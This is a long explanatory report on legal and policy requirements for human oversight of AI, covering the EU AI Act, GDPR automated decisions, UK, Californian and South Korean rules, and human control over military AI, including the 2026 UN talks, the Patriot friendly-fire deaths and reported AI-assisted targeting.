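Rules on human oversight try to prevent harm, unlike liability rules, which deal with it afterwards. The most detailed oversight rules are in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, though its oversight duties don't apply yet. Those duties cover two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group is products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check, as it does with many medical devices. The second is systems used for listed purposes in eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. The bleeding detector would normally be in the first group, and software that screens job applicants in the second.

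A company can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. However, a provider may avoid the duties by classifying a system on the list as not high-risk if it only does preparatory work for an assessment, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. Authorities can challenge that classification later.

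### Article 14, clause by clause

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It mentions in particular risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met, so oversight isn't supposed to make up for poor data or weak testing.

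Under the third paragraph, oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The maker of the bleeding detector could build in separate labels for "not analysed" and "no bleed found", and instruct hospitals to have a radiologist read every unflagged scan. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces, adds that some systems should have built-in limits they can't override.

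The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The hospital examples are illustrations.

| What the overseer must be able to do | With the bleeding detector |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it misses more bleeds on thick slices |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that an unflagged scan invites a quick look |
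| Interpret the output correctly | Know that no flag doesn't mean no bleed |
| Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Move a missed bleed to the top of the list |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Put the list back in order of arrival |

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the first and third rows cover the overseer's knowledge, and the last two cover her causal power. The Article does not address whether she is too tired to concentrate or has a reason to ignore problems.

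The clause on automation bias requires only awareness, which may not help much. The doctors in Pakistan who followed errors planted in an AI's output had all taken a course on evaluating such output critically. A provider could satisfy the clause with an on-screen warning, but asking the radiologist for her own reading first would probably help more.

The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. If each of them accepts one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in 25. But face-recognition software picks out people who look alike, so a lookalike who fools the first person will often fool the second.

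If EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person check disproportionate, they can also waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### What the deployer owes

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A safety officer who can see misses rising but isn't allowed to switch the tool off lacks the necessary authority. But the deployer remains free to organise its own staff, and the Article doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee.

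The hospital would also have to monitor the tool and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must make sure that any input data it controls suit the tool's purpose, so it would have to consider slice thickness before buying a new scanner. If it has reason to believe that using the tool as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use of the tool and promptly tell the provider (or distributor) and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately.

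Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must also tell people when a system helps make decisions about them in one of the eight listed areas. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

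The Act's more general training duty originally required everyone who provides or deploys AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, now requires them only to support the development of that understanding, and states that they needn't guarantee any particular level. The stricter wording on overseers of high-risk systems remains.

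### Systems that keep learning

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life. If the system keeps learning after release, its developers must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of biased outputs "influencing input for future operations" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The city that kept sending its food inspectors to North had this kind of feedback loop, and sending a few to South would be one way to reduce it.

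The rule might not cover the city's software, even if the software were high-risk. The provider could argue that the software doesn't learn, because its dispatch rule never changes and only its records grow. The Article's broader requirement that systems withstand errors arising from their interaction with people might still apply.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in that assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a fresh assessment.

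*Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance, had them assessed and recorded them in the technical documentation. The FDA approves similar change plans for medical devices. Under this exception, a detector could retrain itself every month within assessed limits and legally remain the same system.

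CERRE illustrates the difficulty of drawing the line with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together, these changes are probably substantial. It is much less clear what happens if the retailer only:

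- uses the tool for all its vacancies
- retrains it on the past year's applications
- lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's own settings.

A provider can reduce this uncertainty by having a wide range of changes assessed at the start. This costs more initially but saves its customers trouble later. However, if an assessor accepts too wide a range, the system could change a great deal without anyone having to reassess it.

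The rule also applies to each system separately. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and sounds an alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor then releases an update, within its approved plan, that makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. If the update moves 100 patients from high risk to low, the alarm system will wait longer before warning staff about them, and nobody has tested it with the new ratings. The patients may be less safe even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

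### When a hospital retrains a bought-in tool

If a hospital retrains the bleeding detector on its own scans when the high-risk rules apply, how legal duties are divided between the hospital and the vendor depends mainly on whether the vendor had planned for the retraining.

| | The vendor had this retraining assessed in advance | Nobody assessed it, and it affects compliance or purpose |
|---|---|---|
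| Who is the provider? | The vendor | The hospital, for the retrained version |
| Is a new conformity assessment needed? | No | Yes, even if only this hospital uses the tool |
| Who must make oversight possible (Article 14)? | The vendor | The hospital |
| Who must assign capable overseers (Article 26)? | The hospital | The hospital |
| What does the vendor owe the hospital? | Instructions for using the tool and overseeing it | Documents, known limitations and ways of failing, access for testing |

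In the right-hand column, the hospital is both provider and deployer, so it has to write the instructions that it must then follow. Few hospitals are equipped for this. The 2026 amendments help by specifying what the original vendor must hand over and allowing fines for vendors who refuse. A vendor doesn't have to help if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. As worded, that exception doesn't seem to cover a tool that was high-risk from the start.

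If unplanned retraining affects neither the system's compliance nor its purpose, the hospital remains a deployer. But the hospital can't know whether the retraining has affected them without testing the new version on different scanners and groups of patients, which is much of a provider's work.

### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, Articles 14, 15 and 26 don't yet bind anyone. The first high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July and set these dates:

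| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | They start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Other older systems stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. A system's age is judged by when the first unit of its type and model went on the market. A company that sells its first detector in July 2028 could therefore keep selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 14, and private clinics using them wouldn't have the duties in Article 26. The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid improvements that would count as significant design changes.

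In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of medical-device law that would move medical devices into a category to which most of the AI Act applies only indirectly, through sector-specific rules. The July regulation made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.

Guidance on oversight lags behind guidance on classification. The Commission's May draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the duties is to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14, 15 and 26, among others, but the only deadline it adds, 1 August 2027, is for guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety law.

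A provider that follows an officially recognised technical standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one of the standards the Commission had requested, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The public could comment on it until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. A standard this general probably won't specify how many unflagged scans a hospital radiologist can read carefully in one night.

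### Decisions based "solely" on automation

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

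Because the GDPR's rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it can give an organisation an incentive to add a nominal reviewer. A bank that lets software refuse loans falls under the rule, but if a clerk confirms each refusal, the bank can claim that a human decided. The AI Act's classification rules avoid this incentive.

The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The EU court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would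 owe no explanation and the lender couldn't give one.

The judgment gives more weight to what determines the outcome than to who signs the decision. It doesn't specify how often a lender must depart from the score to avoid drawing strongly on it. A clerk who overturns 1% of refusals is probably not enough, but one who overturns 30% after reading the files probably is.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

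The British law is clearer about token human review but allows more automation. Organisations can generally make significant decisions without a human if they tell the person affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Meaningful involvement is also narrower than meaningful control. A clerk who reads each loan file for ten minutes and has full authority to approve it would surely count as meaningfully involved. But the bank still lacks meaningful control of the scoring system if nobody there understands the score or can get the vendor to correct it.

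### California, South Korea and a British proposal

California's privacy rules define human involvement more concretely. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, must give people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An auditor could check these three requirements more easily than whether involvement is "meaningful", though a business might meet them only on paper to stay outside the rules.

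South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and hiring. The government has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year.

No binding worldwide rule requires human oversight of civilian AI. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

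In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI law. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first. Principles might be quicker to agree on, but a hospital or bank would have no new legal duties until governments turned them into law.

### Can anyone verify effective oversight?

Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate their system is, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to declare how many of the system's errors its overseers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but it can't show whether anyone would press the button in time.

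An experiment could measure what share of errors reviewers catch, but it would have to be large. If reviewers catch about 60% of errors, a regulator would need to watch them handle about 92 errors to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, that means about 4,600 ordinary cases. The regulator could plant errors to save time, but reviewers may behave differently when errors are common.

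Another criticism is that deployers have duties they lack the information to fulfil. A hospital must suspend a tool when it has reason to think the tool is dangerous, but it sees only its own cases and may need months to notice a decline in the tool's performance. The Act partly addresses this because deployers report to the provider, who can compare many hospitals and must supply the oversight instructions. This works only if hospitals notice errors and the provider acts on their reports.

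The law could also produce token reviewers. A regulator can easily check that an employer has named an overseer, so the employer may do nothing more. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the overseer needs a real role. Otherwise, Green's objection to token reviewers would also apply to the Act.

AI agents make the problem worse. Baum and colleagues point out that regimes like Article 14 rely on ideas of oversight developed for systems with identifiable points where a person can step in. An agent takes a long series of small actions, with no obvious point for a person to intervene.

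There are good reasons for the Act to require oversight, but they don't show that anyone will fulfil the duty. Defenders can argue that the Act's second paragraph treats oversight as one safeguard among several, and that the wording has to be loose because it covers exam marking, surgery and border control. A legal duty can also strengthen the overseer's position at work. If a manager complains about delays, a radiologist can reply that the law requires the hospital to give her the authority and support to override the tool.

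### Distrusting the overseers

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux argues that lawmakers should assume overseers will sometimes fail, and design institutions accordingly. Democracies already treat officials this way, with fixed terms, divided powers and courts. Laux derives six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency.

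In a hospital, overseers might have to record why they accepted or rejected an output, and serve for a year before someone reviewed their work. Two people might decide together whether to keep a doubtful tool running. Neither would be in charge of buying tools, so they would have less reason to defend a poor purchase. Patients could see the results and challenge them.

Laux also distinguishes overseers who must take part before a decision is made from those who correct decisions a system has already made. The first kind can end up approving whatever the system recommends, so a hospital would need to check, for example, how often they disagree with it. The second kind may never review a case, so the hospital would need a different check, such as how many cases they open.

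These checks take time, and two people can easily share a bias. But the checks would at least leave evidence of failure that someone outside the department could find.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants proof that human oversight of it works. The EU could adopt a similar rule by adding a trial with realistic overseers to the conformity assessment and requiring the provider to publish the overseers' hit and false-alarm rates next to the system's accuracy. This would suit hiring software, which many employers use in much the same way, better than a tool that each hospital fits into its own routines.

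The proof would also go out of date for an adaptive system, because an update can change where the errors occur. CERRE suggests that regulators treat changes to human oversight as possible substantial modifications. A hospital that halved the number of radiologists checking the tool's output might then have to show again that the remaining ones could check it adequately.

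## What human control is required over military AI?

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, so its oversight rules don't cover weapons. Armed forces must follow the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, and their own governments' policies. No treaty yet sets a standard of human control specifically for AI weapons.

### What the laws of war require

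Three rules matter most to a commander deciding on an attack. Distinction means she may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" she anticipates. The rule on precautions requires her to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians. She must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or the harm would be excessive.

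The fullest version of these rules is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic principles as binding custom.

Software can count vehicles or predict a blast, but judging proportionality also requires comparing values. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked near a market, and software estimates that the strike will kill four civilians. Whether four is excessive depends on the truck's military value, which could change within the hour if the battle it was supplying ends. A machine can apply a limit the commander set that morning, but somebody has to notice when the reason for that limit no longer holds.

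Lawyers judge a commander by what she knew or should have found out at the time, so an honest mistake isn't automatically a violation, but failing to make a feasible check can be.

### Control before anyone releases a weapon

The pilot in Ekelhof's example relied on specialists who had already chosen the target and the bomb. Before a crew receives a mission, a commander has also set the objectives, lawyers have advised, and a commander has approved the target list. AI can be used in any of this work, even if it doesn't control a weapon.

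Involving several people in a strike decision doesn't necessarily mean that several people check each fact. Suppose an analyst labels a building as a barracks from three-year-old images. The weapons specialist picks a bomb suited to a barracks, the lawyer considers whether the expected harm would be proportionate for a barracks, and the commander approves the strike. Four people have reviewed the strike, but only the analyst considered what the building is. A fifth reviewer would provide a check on the label only by looking at newer evidence.

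### Three standards, tested on one drone swarm

Governments disagree about which phrase should describe the human role. An example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* helps to compare the phrases. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. None of the phrases settles outright whether the drones may search the area and attack the tanks one by one, but they point to different answers.

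| Standard | Main users | May the drones hunt the scattered tanks? |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | The Red Cross, campaigners and many states that want a treaty | Only if the commander's judgement already covered the whole search area and period; otherwise a person must decide again |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The United States | Probably, if the search stays within the time, area and other limits the commander intended |
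| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Drafts in the UN talks | More easily in an empty desert than in a town |

"Control" suggests that a person can still influence what happens, whereas a person can exercise "judgment" entirely before launch. That difference matters less than it seems, because advocates of meaningful control also accept some decisions made in advance. The word "appropriate" causes more difficulty because it sets no minimum. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, since the right level of judgment varies with the situation. The right level does vary, since a ship's crew defending against a salvo of missiles has less time for discussion than commanders planning an air raid. But such a flexible standard also makes it hard for an outsider to say that anyone has broken it.

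Allies don't use the same wording either. An article on command responsibility in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, describes three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Britain, for example, promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In a joint operation, one country's analysts might nominate a target that another country's aircraft attacks, and the two countries might differ on how much checking is appropriate.

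### What the American directive permits

The US phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The version of 25 January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets requirements that are more concrete than its best-known phrase. Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. Its controls must be readily understandable to trained operators and show which actions the operator or the machine performs.

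Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again from three before use in the field. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review.

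The drone swarm is hard to place in these categories. While the tanks are together, they look like a specific target group, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. Once they scatter, the swarm itself has to determine which tanks belonged to the formation. Just Security says this arguably breaks the chain of human judgment, and recommends that the Pentagon define how narrow a target group must be. Otherwise a developer might avoid the senior review by describing "any armoured vehicle in this valley" as a group.

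A weapon's category can also depend on the orders for its use rather than on its design. The maker of the Altius drone reportedly designed it to find and track targets by itself, but an operator still decides on each attack. An army could remove that step without rebuilding the drone.

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. In 2023 a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify "appropriate levels". The policy also faces the argument, reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, that the United States may have to build such weapons if its competitors do.

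The policy may also be about to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, with annual reviews to follow. Any new version would replace the wording quoted here. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

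### The UN talks in 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. In 2023 a group of government experts began drafting elements of a possible agreement. In its drafts, the group described an autonomous weapon, roughly, as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. It also called for context-appropriate human judgement and control.

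The group adopted its final report at the start of September 2026. The Spanish newspaper *Público* described it in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) as a text that defines autonomous weapons but dilutes control over them. The South Korean magazine 한겨레21 likewise reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that the text had lost wording on human control and protection. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the report didn't reflect all the progress states had made, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

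The convention's Review Conference, which met from 16 to 21 November, had to decide whether to start negotiating. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. Early on, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the proposed outcome became a "framework protocol", then a "protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 a.m. the text no longer contained either phrase.

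States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do this, and governments will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The positions behind this outcome were:

- The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.
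- Russia contended that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
- Israel has long argued in these talks that existing law is enough, and has opposed a new treaty.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.
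- The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a statement from the ICRC (2026), regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules.

The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". It keeps the large military powers in the talks, and a treaty they ignored might restrain only states that were already cautious. But each of those powers can also block the next step. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither ban, but both bans made the weapons harder to defend politically.

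*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said that after a launch, "everything will be dead" throughout the target area. The commander chose that area, as one would for a sensor-fused shell, and the drones then selected which people within it to attack.

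Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limit the targets, area and duration of use for all others. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on the ICRC's law blog, argues again for banning anti-personnel systems. One reason to treat people differently from tanks is that soldiers become protected from attack as soon as they surrender or are badly wounded, and a sensor may not detect the change.

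### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system's record in the 2003 Iraq war is among the best evidence of how supervision fails in combat, although the system follows fixed rules and doesn't learn. On 23 March a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

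According to the British inquiry into the first case, the software wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Its criteria for such missiles were based on many types used around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal probably wasn't working. The crew of the battery had about a minute to decide, and they lacked the wider picture that other units could have given them because they were still waiting for communications equipment.

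The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. It had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

In the second case, according to the analyst Paul Scharre, a false ballistic-missile track appeared on the screens. An officer ordered the launchers into a ready state so that they could fire if necessary. But the battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough for the system to fire.

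The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system's operation had been largely automatic and recommended more operator involvement. Automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Crews therefore needed practice in questioning the system's identifications.

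John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the Patriot missile system for decades, blamed the army's assumption that automation reduced the need for training. He wanted crews to develop expertise instead of rehearsing drills. He argued that without that expertise, they are operating "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of its official label.

A Patriot operator who can veto a launch could appear to satisfy the American standard, and the present directive exempts such systems from senior review when they defend manned sites or vehicles against sudden attack by aircraft or missiles. Other rules in the directive, including those on realistic testing and readily understandable controls, would address some of the failures. The battery that shot down the Tornado would fail Article 36's version of meaningful control because its crew lacked accurate information about what they were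 attacking. The 2003 deaths are therefore a reason to prefer a standard that covers training and information as well as the veto.

In June 2026, US Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon about the 90-day revision. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and warned that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents (Gallego, 2026).

### Maven and the school in Minab

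On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled system that helps staff find and process targets, supported the campaign. During the war, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab. Accounts of the strike mix facts with claims that nobody has yet confirmed:

| Status | Claim |
|---|---|
| Established | The strike killed about 120 children, and Maven was in use during the campaign |
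| Reported | Outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI led to the strike |
| Reported | Maven was running Anthropic's Claude model at the time |
| Disputed | Maven's software was partly at fault |
| Unknown | What Claude contributed, if anything, and what the people who approved the strike had seen |

The reported causes come from press accounts that cite US officials. Newsweek reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which built Claude, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

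Maven reportedly helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The rate alone doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the targets properly. If 20 teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Staff can also prepare many targets weeks before a war. This allows more time for careful review, but the intelligence can go out of date before the strike, so somebody has to check it again shortly beforehand.

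If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, a rule that a person must approve each attack would not have saved the children, because a person could have approved the strike in good faith based on the same outdated file. More useful safeguards would have been a recent image of the building, a prominent date on the evidence, and someone with the authority to stop the strike when a warning came in.

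### When a person is formally in charge

Rules on autonomous weapons may not cover Maven. The Department of Defense excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" from Directive 3000.09, and a program that ranks targets on a screen doesn't fire anything. The definition in the UN drafts has a similar effect, because it doesn't count a system as an autonomous weapon if a person orders each strike. Just Security points out that in future most of the autonomy may lie outside the weapon. Companies already promote "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and test courses of action for commanders. A human would still choose among the options, but software would have selected them and the evidence for each.

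In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during Israel's campaign in Gaza. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check information. If the officers' account is accurate, they approved these strikes without meaningfully controlling them.

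Governments that oppose new rules can correctly reply that existing law still applies to military AI. The duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target applies whether the information came from a spy, a satellite or a chatbot, so "the computer recommended it" is a poor defence. But that standard is hard to apply when the software's speed determines how much time each case gets. A commander could argue that longer checks weren't feasible at 1,000 targets a day, although she chose that pace.

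A rule for decision-support systems could require staff to record how old the evidence is, how long each reviewer had and how many proposed targets they turned down. A low refusal rate wouldn't prove carelessness, since the proposals might be good. Exercises in which instructors plant schools and hospitals among the proposed targets would be a better test of how careful reviewers are.

### Can commanders be held responsible?

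Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable if she knew or should have known that forces under her control were committing war crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine depends on a crime by subordinates. A drone can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would usually have to treat it as a weapon and show that the commander's own decision to use it was criminal.

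It is difficult to hold a commander criminally responsible for a mistake. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an officer who attacks a school in the sincere belief that it is a barracks has neither. In the example of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would answer for a later unlawful attack. Even without proof that the commander intended the harm, the state must make reparation if its forces broke the law, and military discipline can punish carelessness that isn't a war crime.

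The commander who approved a strike is also not always the right person to blame. If she could not have known that the database was years old, more of the blame may belong to the officers who let it go out of date or bought a tool that hid the dates. Focusing on the last approval could make her another moral crumple zone.

### Control across a system's life

Research for NATO has shifted its focus away from the moment of firing. In a 2019 paper for a NATO research meeting, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of Britain's defence laboratory, described meaningful human control roughly as people's ability to make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. This includes future effects, so it covers decisions about requirements, training data and tests as well as the decision to attack. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione,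 Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) similarly combines meaningful human control with design limits and oversight throughout a system's life.

Directive 3000.09 already contains part of this approach. It requires a new senior review when a changed version of an approved autonomous weapon differs so substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The armed services must also watch for changes in the weapon or its environment that call for more testing.

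This rule will be hard to apply to weapons that learn. Suppose engineers retrain a drone every two weeks because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. If each new version needs two rounds of approval by senior officials, it may be obsolete before anyone can use it. If no version needs review, ten small changes could turn a drone that recognises tanks into one that also attacks tractors. Reviewers could approve a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. But a weapon's test cases would go out of date sooner than a medical device's, because the enemy is trying to defeat the weapon's software.

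The White House memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which may leave less time for tests. But it also calls for rigorous testing and requires that AI be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it.

### Who may limit a military model?

The company that trains a general-purpose AI model holds much of the control over it, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how much of that control Anthropic should keep. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association recounts that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

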